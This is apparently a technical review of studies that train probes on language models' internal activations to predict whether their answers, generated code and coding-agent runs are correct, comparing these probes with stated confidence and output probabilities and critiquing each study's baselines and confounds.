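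Across all three models and four kinds of question, the probe ranked answers better than every output score. On average, the share of pairs it ordered correctly was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best alternative, which was always P(True). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies widely between models. Gekhman and colleagues also had the models write out a confidence score, on several scales, but left it out of the main comparison because it did badly. The probe's lead over what a user would read is therefore probably larger than these figures. However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on graded answers, which P(True) was not.

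Each training example paired the model's most likely answer with a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, so the probe could also have learned to favour answers that the model is likely to write. That would not explain the 9% of questions in which the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This hidden knowledge is hard to use. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) provided initial evidence, according to Gekhman and colleagues, that a probe can improve answers by picking the best of 30 samples. Their own probe picked from 1,000 samples and raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while taking the most probable sample gave 22.3%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

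*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a related gap on multiple-choice questions. It trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was more accurate than the model's own answers on every benchmark, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. When the model answers wrongly, its activations can therefore be used to predict both the correct option and the wrong one it chooses. However, the first probe learned from labelled answers to each benchmark, so some of its higher accuracy may come from learning the task rather than from knowledge the model failed to use.

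### Answers inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, often reaching several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split this text wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a change of course. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the answer in each piece, then trained a probe to predict the grade from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece.

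On six open reasoning models, the probes had AUROCs from roughly 0.7 to over 0.9, with better results on mathematics than on logic puzzles and in larger models. These results include GSM8K, on which the question-only probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had failed. The difference fits the idea that evidence of success appears as the model works through the problem. Zhang and colleagues also read activations before the intermediate answer was complete. On another mathematics set, accuracy a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning was 14 points below its peak, and near the end it was 5 points below.

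Zhang and colleagues mainly compare the probe with the model's behaviour, not its stated confidence. The models often kept reasoning after they had reached a correct answer. Stopping them once the probe's confidence was high enough cut token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information. The extra reasoning may also be ordinary checking, which would look wasteful only to someone who already knew which answers were correct, and the probe was trained on answers already marked correct or incorrect.

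The probes had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.01 to 0.14 on the datasets they were trained on. When Zhang and colleagues applied a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems to AIME, a much harder competition, its AUROC was still 0.76 but its ECE rose to 0.28. A probe has a calibration advantage over stated confidence only when the success rate in its training data is similar to the success rate on the tasks where it is used.

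### Comparing three signals at once

When Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probe and with agreement among sampled answers, stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. A standard decomposition of the Brier score explains the difference:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration error, much as ECE does. Resolution measures how far the success rate at each confidence level differs from the overall success rate, so a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones well has high resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate and was about 0.20 for all three signals. Stated confidence and the probe had almost the same reliability, at 0.002. The probe had a resolution of 0.052, against 0.032 for stated confidence, so its advantage here was in separating right answers from wrong ones, the opposite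 of the result for Eternis-Forecaster. Agreement among ten sampled answers had the highest resolution, at 0.064, but takes about ten times as much computation.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Ghosh and colleagues point out. They planned 30 combinations of model and task but had all three signals for only ten. They trained their probe on agreement rather than correctness, so it would tend to give a high score to a question on which the model makes the same mistake every time. They also planned to compare a 7-billion-parameter model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, but the earlier version used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea", so the two could not be usefully compared.

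On 86 questions, stated confidence was below 0.5 and agreement among samples was above it, while the reverse was true on only 9. This imbalance is weak evidence that the models understated their confidence far more often than they overstated it, because recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5 in nine of the ten combinations, so the reverse case could rarely occur. All 95 questions came from three combinations, and without the cutoff, the average difference between the two signals was close to zero.

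The correlation between stated confidence and the probe's scores was just as sensitive to processing, rising from 0.09 for the raw scores to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately for every combination. Most of that increase comes from differences in difficulty between combinations, because calibration pulls both signals towards each combination's average success rate.

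The table gives AUROC for ranking and ECE for calibration unless otherwise noted. For studies that did not test stated confidence, it gives the closest alternative or leaves the entry blank.

| Study | Model | Task | Probe | Stated confidence | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six open models | Trivia | AUROC 0.73–0.83 | AUROC 0.50–0.64 | Ranking |
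| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Short sums | AUROC 0.835 | AUROC 0.913 | None; statement ranks better |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six open models | Word problems (GSM8K) | AUROC 0.50–0.60 | AUROC 0.50–0.60 | None |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Forecasting | AUROC 0.756, ECE 0.044 | AUROC 0.758, ECE 0.093 | Calibration |
| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | Forecasting | AUROC 0.768, ECE 0.054 | AUROC 0.669, ECE 0.287 | Calibration; ranking uncertain |
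| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Forecasting | AUROC 0.783, ECE 0.102 | AUROC 0.691, ECE 0.255 | Both |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with DCPO | Competition mathematics | AUROC 0.929, ECE 0.143 | AUROC at most 0.865, ECE 0.125 after rescaling | Ranking |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models | Factual questions and mathematics | Resolution 0.052, ECE 0.050 | Resolution 0.032, ECE 0.037 | Ranking |
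| Gekhman and colleagues | Three open models | Several answers to one factual question | 14% (Llama) to 57% (Gemma) above the best output score | P(True) instead | Ranking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six reasoning models | Intermediate answers in mathematics and logic | AUROC about 0.7 to over 0.9, ECE 0.01–0.14 | – | No comparison |

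## Probes on the correctness of generated code

Gekhman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a language model to grade answers, so any grading mistakes went into the labels that trained their probes. Generated code doesn't need a model to grade it, because it can be run against tests. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. Tests can miss errors, so some programs labeled correct will be wrong. Code also makes it easy to compare attempts at the same task, since a model can write ten programs for one problem and often only some of them pass.

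### Probes on finished programs

Bui and colleagues had five open code models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, write ten solutions to every task in HumanEval (164 short problems), MBPP (500) and DevEval (1,825 tasks that each ask for code within an existing software project). Their method, OPENIA, saves the activations at one layer and one token for each solution and trains a classifier on them to predict whether the solution passed. For example, one HumanEval task asks for a function that reports whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The code ends with the token "False", which the function returns if the balance never falls below zero, and the activations at that token can contain information about the whole task and program.

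OPENIA was up to 20% more accurate than classifiers that read only the code, and up to twice as accurate as zero-shot methods, which judge code without training on labelled examples. On DevEval, its F1 score was up to three times as high as the baselines' scores. F1 combines the share of programs called correct that are correct with the share of correct programs that the classifier finds. These are the best results from many combinations, and accuracy and F1 both depend heavily on how often the model writes correct code. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B passed in 1,294 of 1,640 attempts on HumanEval, so calling every program correct would give an accuracy of 79% and an F1 of 0.88. On DevEval it passed in 25% of attempts, so calling every program wrong would give an accuracy of 75%.

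The best layer and token for a probe may differ between models. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, trained classifiers on MBPP programs and tested them on HumanEval programs. The last token of the response worked best for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder 7B, but the last token of the code worked best for Code Llama 7B. At the last token, the F1 score for Magicoder was 40% higher at the final layer than at the first, while the score for DeepSeek Coder barely changed with depth. Their method, AutoProbe, takes activations from several layers at the first and last tokens of both the response and the code. It learns a weight for each vector, then classifies the weighted combination. AutoProbe was up to 18% more accurate than OPENIA at predicting whether code was secure. In tests of robustness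 to code complexity, it beat other methods by up to 19% at predicting whether code compiled and by up to 111% at predicting whether it worked.

Results from newer models suggest that a probe usually needs to read only one well-chosen token. For a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) tested four open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Probes that read one token had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic programming challenges, and 0.64 to 0.73 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call software libraries. A network that read the activations of every token from the start of the code to the end of the response beat these probes in only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Klassert suggests that neighbouring tokens carry much the same information, so reading more of them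 mainly adds noise. That network works differently from AutoProbe, so its results don't show whether AutoProbe's weighting would help these models.

Klassert also compared a probe with six methods that recalibrate a model's output probabilities, using programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote for LiveCodeBench. The probe had a Brier skill score of 0.589, and the best recalibration method had 0.468. This score is the fraction by which a method reduces the Brier score compared with always guessing the average success rate. Correcting the scale of the output probabilities therefore does not eliminate the probe's advantage, at least for this model and benchmark.

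### Contrasting correct and incorrect solutions

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared an internal signal with what the model writes about the code. One of their tasks is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Code Llama 7B assigned a higher probability to a wrong solution, which steps through the odd positions, than to the correct one. Its stated confidence didn't favour the correct solution either.

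To find the internal signal, they paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. The model read each solution after the task description, in a prompt that didn't mention correctness, and they saved the last token's activations at every layer. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, then subtracted the mean difference from each result. Principal component analysis gave the direction along which these differences varied most. They chose the direction's sign so that correct programs tended to score higher, and chose the layer with the highest accuracy on a separate set of tasks. They scored new programs by the position of their activations along this direction, using a different prompt that asked the model to consider "the amount of correctness" in the code.

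The tests covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using HumanEval and BigCodeBench. In the main test, each method picked the correct program out of four candidates for the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain a good result. The method beat the average token probability of each program and two measures of the model's own judgement, P(True) and a confidence label on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The label was weighted by its probability, so this measure holds slightly more information than a user would see. The method was right 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, which is well above the 25% expected from guessing but still leaves many errors.

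Such a score can also pick the best of several programs without running any tests. On HumanEval, this solved 21.3% more tasks than taking the model's direct answer, compared with 17.7% more for RankEF, a ranker trained for the purpose. On BigCodeBench, it solved 51.1% more, but picking a sample at random already solved 32.5% more, so using the score improved on random choice by roughly 14% (1.511/1.325 ≈ 1.14).

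The correct program in each training pair was the benchmark's reference solution, and the incorrect one was a model's failed attempt. The direction may therefore partly separate two styles of code, such as one-line solutions from loops. Ranking a model's own samples is a better test in this respect because the same model wrote all of them.

### Predicting success from the prompt

A probe on a finished program could get its score from information about the program or about the problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. Qwen3-4B attempted each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks once and passed 178. A linear probe trained on these activations to predict the outcome had a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the tasks.

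Di Cicco's surface baseline, a classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt, had an AUROC of 0.657, and three more flexible kinds of classifier did no better. He then removed the effect of length from the activations. He fitted a straight line predicting each of their 2,560 values from prompt length, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the predictions. A probe on what remained had an AUROC of 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

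But length is only one visible feature of a problem. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and the study has no baseline that uses these labels or the words of the problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a classifier given only the question beat their probe on trivia, and the same could be true of programming problems. The probe could be detecting how hard the problem is for any programmer, or how well this model handles problems of its type. It can't be detecting a bug, because no code exists yet.

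Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much reading a program helps a probe predict whether it is correct. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs for LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. Campos and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on activations from three places: the last token of the prompt, the last token of the code as the model wrote it, and a separate pass in which the model read the finished program and answered whether it was correct. They scored each probe by pooled AUROC, which mixes programs for different problems, and by within-problem AUROC, which compares only programs for the same problem.

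| Model | Where the probe reads | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Last prompt token | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Last code token | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Separate judging pass | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Last prompt token | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Last code token | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Separate judging pass | 0.851 | 0.772 |

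The prompt-only probe's within-problem score is at chance, as expected, because programs for the same problem share a prompt. For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe the code barely changes the pooled AUROC, and the within-problem AUROC is a modest 0.620. This model's pooled score near 0.9 therefore mostly reflects which problems it can solve. For gpt-oss, the code adds much more, and the within-problem AUROC of 0.781 is good evidence that the activations carry information about the particular program.

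The OPENIA, AutoProbe and thesis results all pool programs from different problems, so their scores mix the ability to identify problems the model is likely to get wrong with the ability to tell correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. A pooled score still helps someone decide which problems need a human check, but it helps little in choosing which of ten programs for one problem to keep.

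### Small faults and changed prompts

If a probe detects bugs, it should be able to learn from pairs of programs that differ only by a bug. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested this with the same four models and two benchmarks as Ribeiro and Devanbu. They took correct solutions and made one small edit to each, such as changing a 5 to a 6, replacing "equals" with "does not equal", or deleting a statement. They kept only the edited programs that failed the tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

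A direction learned from these pairs was 83.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind on BigCodeBench and 71.6% accurate on HumanEval. When used to pick the correct program from four candidates, as in the earlier study, it was right 19.6% of the time on BigCodeBench, below the 25% expected from guessing. A direction learned from models' real failed attempts was right 56.7% of the time. The two directions were much closer on HumanEval, at 47.6% and 52.8% respectively.

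Part of the BigCodeBench failure came from choosing the wrong layer. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy to 32.9%, but even the best layer gave only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction learned from real attempts. Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether the direction depended on names or style by adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs that failed in the same way, and accuracy hardly changed.

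Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a copy with one fault is a different ability from judging an independent attempt, which may use another algorithm. Their edits may also be unlike the mistakes that models make, which would weaken the test. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a single internal direction for correctness that any set of correct and incorrect programs would reveal.

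Accuracy also depends on the prompt and the reading position. One direction for BigCodeBench was right 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the test prompt mentioned correctness, and 37% to 55% when it didn't. Averaging activations over the whole response beat reading the last token on BigCodeBench (71% to 77% against 48% to 54%), but on HumanEval the last token was better (65% to 75% against 50% to 64%). Across 576 combinations of settings, the only choice that was better on both benchmarks was computing the direction as a difference of averages, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did for trivia, instead of by principal component analysis. This may be partly because principal component analysis centres the data. If every difference runs from incorrect to correct, centring removes the average difference, which is the vector that the simpler method uses.

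Directions also transferred poorly from other sources of training data. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy fell from 52% with its own tasks to 35% with tasks from MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, and 22% with tasks written by a language model. On HumanEval, it fell from 50% to 43% and 42%, respectively. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't compare these weaker directions with stated confidence, so their study doesn't show whether the directions still beat it.

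### New benchmarks and programming languages

Campos and colleagues made a related comparison, using the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its program is correct. This is P(True) with "Yes" in place of "True", and it needs labelled programs only to choose one scaling parameter. The table gives pooled AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests.

| Training and test programs | Qwen3-Coder: P(Yes) | Qwen3-Coder: probe | gpt-oss: P(Yes) | gpt-oss: probe |
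|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.793 |
| Both from BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| LiveCodeBench, then BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| BigCodeBench, then LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 |
| Same programming language | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| Different programming language | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |

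The probe's advantage is largest when the training and test programs are in the same language, at 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.16 for gpt-oss. In a new language, it shrinks to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder (not statistically significant) and to almost nothing for gpt-oss. On a new benchmark, the probe is level with P(Yes) or worse. For Qwen3-Coder, two other kinds of signal keep a significant lead of about 0.05 in a new language. One of them, the direction that Ribeiro and Devanbu introduced, loses only 0.009. Neither keeps a significant lead for gpt-oss.

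Among programs for the same problem, every method was weak in a new language, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.64, and P(Yes) did best for Qwen3-Coder. Much of the signal that survives a shift therefore reflects which problems the model tends to fail, and the model's output already contains most of that information. Users don't see P(Yes), however, and Campos and colleagues didn't ask for a written percentage. They also made gpt-oss, a reasoning model, answer immediately. When they let it reason first, on 498 programs, the AUROC of P(Yes) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the reasoning took about 1,100 tokens per program.

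They also tested whether activations reveal when the model's own judgement is wrong. Both models were mediocre judges of their programs, with balanced accuracies (the mean of their accuracy on passing and on failing programs) between 57% and 74%. When the language stayed the same, a probe predicted whether a judgement was right with an AUROC of 0.761 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.774 for gpt-oss. The probability of the answer reached only 0.644 and 0.542, so in this setting the activations held information that the output probability did not. In a new language the probe fell to 0.668 for both models, and on a new benchmark it was close to chance, at 0.476 to 0.516.

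Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the activation that determines the model's answer, to find a more durable signal. They ran the model on two programs, copied six dimensions of the activation from one run into the other, and adjusted which dimensions they copied until the second run gave the first run's answer. A probe on only these six dimensions had an AUROC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for probes on six random dimensions. On average, its AUROC was 0.042 higher than that of the best method that didn't use this technique.

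The result did not hold for gpt-oss. At some of its layers, copying the six dimensions determined the answer in more than 90% of cases, but a probe on them had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58. So the part of the activation that controls the model's judgement can contain almost no information about whether that judgement is right.

### Locating the faulty line

Most of these probes give one score for the whole program, which doesn't show a developer where the fault is. Klassert tried to score individual lines. An automated step repaired each incorrect program from two of the models, and Klassert labelled the lines that differed between the two versions as faulty, then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations at each token. One way to score a line was to take its highest token score.

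When the programs were a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, finding the faulty lines was substantially harder than predicting whether a whole program was correct. Results were better for programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three highest-scoring lines included at least one faulty line for 81% of these programs. How impressive this is depends on how long the programs are and how many lines the repair changed. In a 20-line program with four changed lines, three lines picked at random would include a changed one about half the time. A repair can also rewrite lines that were not at fault, which makes a hit easier. The 81% is evidence that activations can help rank suspect lines once a test has failed, but it doesn't show that a probe can find a bug in an untested program.

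## Probes on agent runs

A coding agent takes dozens of steps, reading files, making edits and running tests, but the benchmark usually gives one result for the whole run. Researchers who want to probe such an agent have to decide which tokens' activations to use, how to combine them, and what the label "failed" means at a step long before the failure.

### Labels and tokens

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at a given step as the probability that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It does not define confidence by whether the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes, so several actions may be right at the same step.

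Under this definition, an early prediction can be correct without separating successful runs from failed ones. Suppose an agent solves a task in six attempts out of ten, and all ten begin with the same three commands and reasoning. After the third command, the correct confidence is 0.6 for every attempt, and no probe can rank them, just as a probe that reads only the prompt can't rank programs written for the same problem.

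The simplest way to train a probe is to label every step with the run's final outcome, but this marks a mistake as a success if the agent later corrects it. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, instead estimate how promising each step is by restarting the agent from that step several times and averaging the final rewards. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, avoid the problem by labelling the current state of the program instead of the run.

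The tokens a probe reads determine when it can be used. A probe that reads the last token of each action can warn someone during the run, while one that averages activations over all the actions gives its score only at the end. A probe that reads at the halfway point can't be used during the run either, because nobody knows where halfway is until the run is over. For this reason, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) places its checkpoints after a fixed number of turns.

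### The state of the program

Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 software tasks, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro. The agents used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, and made up to ten attempts at each task. After every edit, the researchers evaluated that version of the project for four properties:

- whether the code parses or compiles;
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests;
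- whether fewer tests fail than at the start;
- whether any test that passed at the start now fails.

Each token the agent generated received the labels of the most recent edit, and tokens before the first edit received the labels of the original program. Silva and colleagues saved activations at every fifth token from five layers, then trained a linear probe for each property and layer. They kept all attempts at a task in the same data split.

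The best probes for passing the tests had an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna on both benchmarks. Those for reducing the number of failing tests were similar, at 0.81 and 0.84 for Qwen and 0.71 and 0.72 for Laguna. Middle layers generally worked best. When Silva and colleagues applied probes trained on one benchmark to the other, the AUROC for passing the tests fell to between 0.77 and 0.78 for Qwen and between 0.65 and 0.67 for Laguna. They report a range of 0.63 to 0.78 across both properties, but one Laguna probe for fewer failing tests reached only 0.615.

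The only control was retraining the probes on shuffled labels, which lowered the AUROC to about 0.50. This shows that the probes did not get their scores just by having thousands of weights to fit, but it leaves open which information in the activations they used.

When an agent runs tests, the results enter its context and affect the activations at later tokens, so a probe could score well by detecting that a recent test run printed errors. Silva and colleagues define the representation they are looking for as one encoded independently of the visible tokens, but their experiment doesn't separate it from information in those tokens. It would have been useful to compare the probes with a classifier given the tool outputs as text, or to evaluate them only on the steps between an edit and the next test run. The tests an agent chooses to run may also not be the ones that decide the label, so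 a probe that relied only on their output would make errors, as these probes do.

The labelling rule creates another shortcut. Every step before the first edit is labelled as failing the tests, because the program hasn't been repaired yet. Suppose, for illustration, that every run has 50 steps, the first 20 come before any edit, and the program passes in half of the other 30. A score of 0 before the first edit and 1 after it would rank 20 of the 35 failing steps below all the passing ones and tie the other 15 with them, giving an AUROC of (20 + 7.5)/35 = 0.79. Much of the result could therefore come from recognising the stage of the run. Both shortcuts would also work on a new benchmark, so the transfer results don't rule them out.

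On SWE-bench Pro, which contains several programming languages, Laguna's probe for whether code parses may mainly recognise the language. Its AUROC was already 0.760 at the first layer, which has done little processing of the program, compared with 0.779 at the best layer. On SWE-bench Verified, where almost every version of the code parses, no parsing probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.59. Neither model's parsing probes transferred well between the benchmarks.

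### Predicting later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program some number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the current program passes the tests was about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps ahead, and to about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. They call the distance over which prediction stays above chance the agent's "latent programming horizon" and estimate it at roughly 25 steps. They interpret this to mean that the activations encode properties of code the agent has not yet written.

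The result has simpler explanations. The median run contained only two edits, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later, and a probe that predicts its present state will then also predict the later one. Task difficulty could explain why the curve levels off above chance, because a probe that recognises easy tasks would keep a small advantage at any distance. A stronger test would include only steps followed by another edit and compare attempts at the same task. Silva and colleagues point out that their probes show what can be decoded from the activations, not what the agent uses when it chooses an edit.

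### Comparing attempts at the same task

Silva and colleagues released runs with ten attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, so attempts at the same task can be compared. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used these runs to ask whether a monitor can tell which attempts at a task will fail. In their example, an agent solved one task in Django, a Python web framework, nine times out of ten and another Django task only once in ten. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but exactly 0.5 within either task.

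They write the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A_within covers pairs of a successful and a failed run of the same task by the same model, and A_cross covers all other pairs. The weight w is the share of pairs of the first type, which was 0.00068 in the Laguna runs. If a monitor went from guessing to perfect prediction within each task, and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

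On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the other attempts at the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the same kind of predictor had a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration. Published monitors that read agent trajectories have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, so a monitor could reach such scores with little or no information about the particular run.

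Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut the recorded runs after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and replayed the stored tokens through the model. They trained linear probes on the last token's activations from four layers to predict the run's final outcome, and compared them with a baseline that used only token position and the number of turns. They report that, early in a run, these probes only weakly distinguished successful from failed runs of the same task, as did monitors that read only the visible trajectory. Early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The Laguna data were sufficient to reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, so the test may have missed a weaker signal.

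This doesn't contradict the 0.73 that Silva and colleagues report for Laguna, because they predicted the state of the current program throughout the run, while the probes here predicted the final outcome from the first few turns. A run-specific signal may also appear later in the run. On one set of coding runs, a classifier using visible features had a within-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty, but on another set it stayed at chance.

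Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. Stopping unpromising runs early helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Using information about task difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt worked better than stopping runs early.

### Action vectors and the path between them

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested two internal signals on agents that solve short interactive tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. The agents ran on three open coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters and had up to ten turns.

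Their action probe reads the final layer at the last token of each action. It leaves out the final command that submits the work, because a probe might otherwise learn from the form of that command. For a run with n remaining actions, it averages the vectors:

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n

It then rescales each number in ā and reduces the vector to 64 principal components, u. It computes the probability of success as sigmoid(w·u + b), then rescales the scores without changing their order. Because the average covers the whole run, the experiment tests predictions made after the run ends. Mammen and colleagues suggest using the probe to stop an agent before an action takes effect, but this would need a separate test.

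Their other method, called Latent Trajectory Dynamics, uses the amount and direction of change between successive activation vectors. For vectors h_t and h_(t+1), two of its basic quantities are:

cosine displacement = 1 − (h_t · h_(t+1)) / (‖h_t‖ ‖h_(t+1)‖)

relative displacement = ‖h_(t+1) − h_t‖ / ‖h_t‖

The bars denote a vector's length. Cosine displacement is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, and relative displacement measures the size of the change. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from the first vector to the last, divided by the total distance travelled. It is 1 if the activations move in a straight line and close to 0 if they travel far but end near where they started. A logistic classifier combines 28 such features.

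Mammen and colleagues compared both methods with calibrated token confidence and with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a classifier that uses 48 features of the token probabilities over the run. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Token confidence | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Latent Trajectory Dynamics | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
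| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
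| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe ranked runs best in eight of the nine settings. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, which had only about 45 successful runs, so the ordering of the methods there is uncertain. Latent Trajectory Dynamics ranked runs better than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in five settings and worse in four, which is weak support for the idea that the shape of the path matters.

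The probes had no general advantage in calibration. One of the two external baselines had the lowest ECE in six settings, but sometimes only because its confidence was nearly constant. For example, token confidence for DeepSeek on Python had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520. Its Brier score of 0.230 was about the same as the score from always predicting the 35.6% success rate (0.356 × 0.644 ≈ 0.229). However, an internal method had the lowest Brier score in every setting.

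The study didn't include the agents' stated confidence as a baseline, so it doesn't measure the gap between what their activations show and what they say. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether the action probe detects failing runs or hard tasks. A classifier given only the task description would have helped distinguish the two. A baseline using the text of the run would also have been useful, since an agent that has just read an error message is more likely to fail, and its next action vector may reflect the message.

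### Games, shops and simulated houses

Early prediction seems to work better in simpler environments. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) probed three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, a simulated online store. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the first six rounds. Each probe uses the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run will fail.

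The surface baseline used token confidence, the lengths of the output and the context, and the number of earlier error messages. It was barely better than chance in the first round and became informative around the third or fourth. The probes generally did as well in the first round as the baseline did in any round, although for Llama on WebShop they became informative only after two rounds. Adding the surface features to the probes did not improve them.

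Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs that were likely to fail. In the best cases, this saved 60.2% of generated tokens on TextCraft and 54.9% on WebShop, with thresholds chosen to let about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded finish. A probe could save tokens by stopping every attempt at a hopeless task, even if it couldn't tell attempts at the same task apart. The probes' early advantage over the surface baseline could also come from task difficulty, because the activations reflect the task's content from the first round and the baseline did not include it. Ruan and colleagues ran eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task, so their data would allow a test of whether the probes can distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

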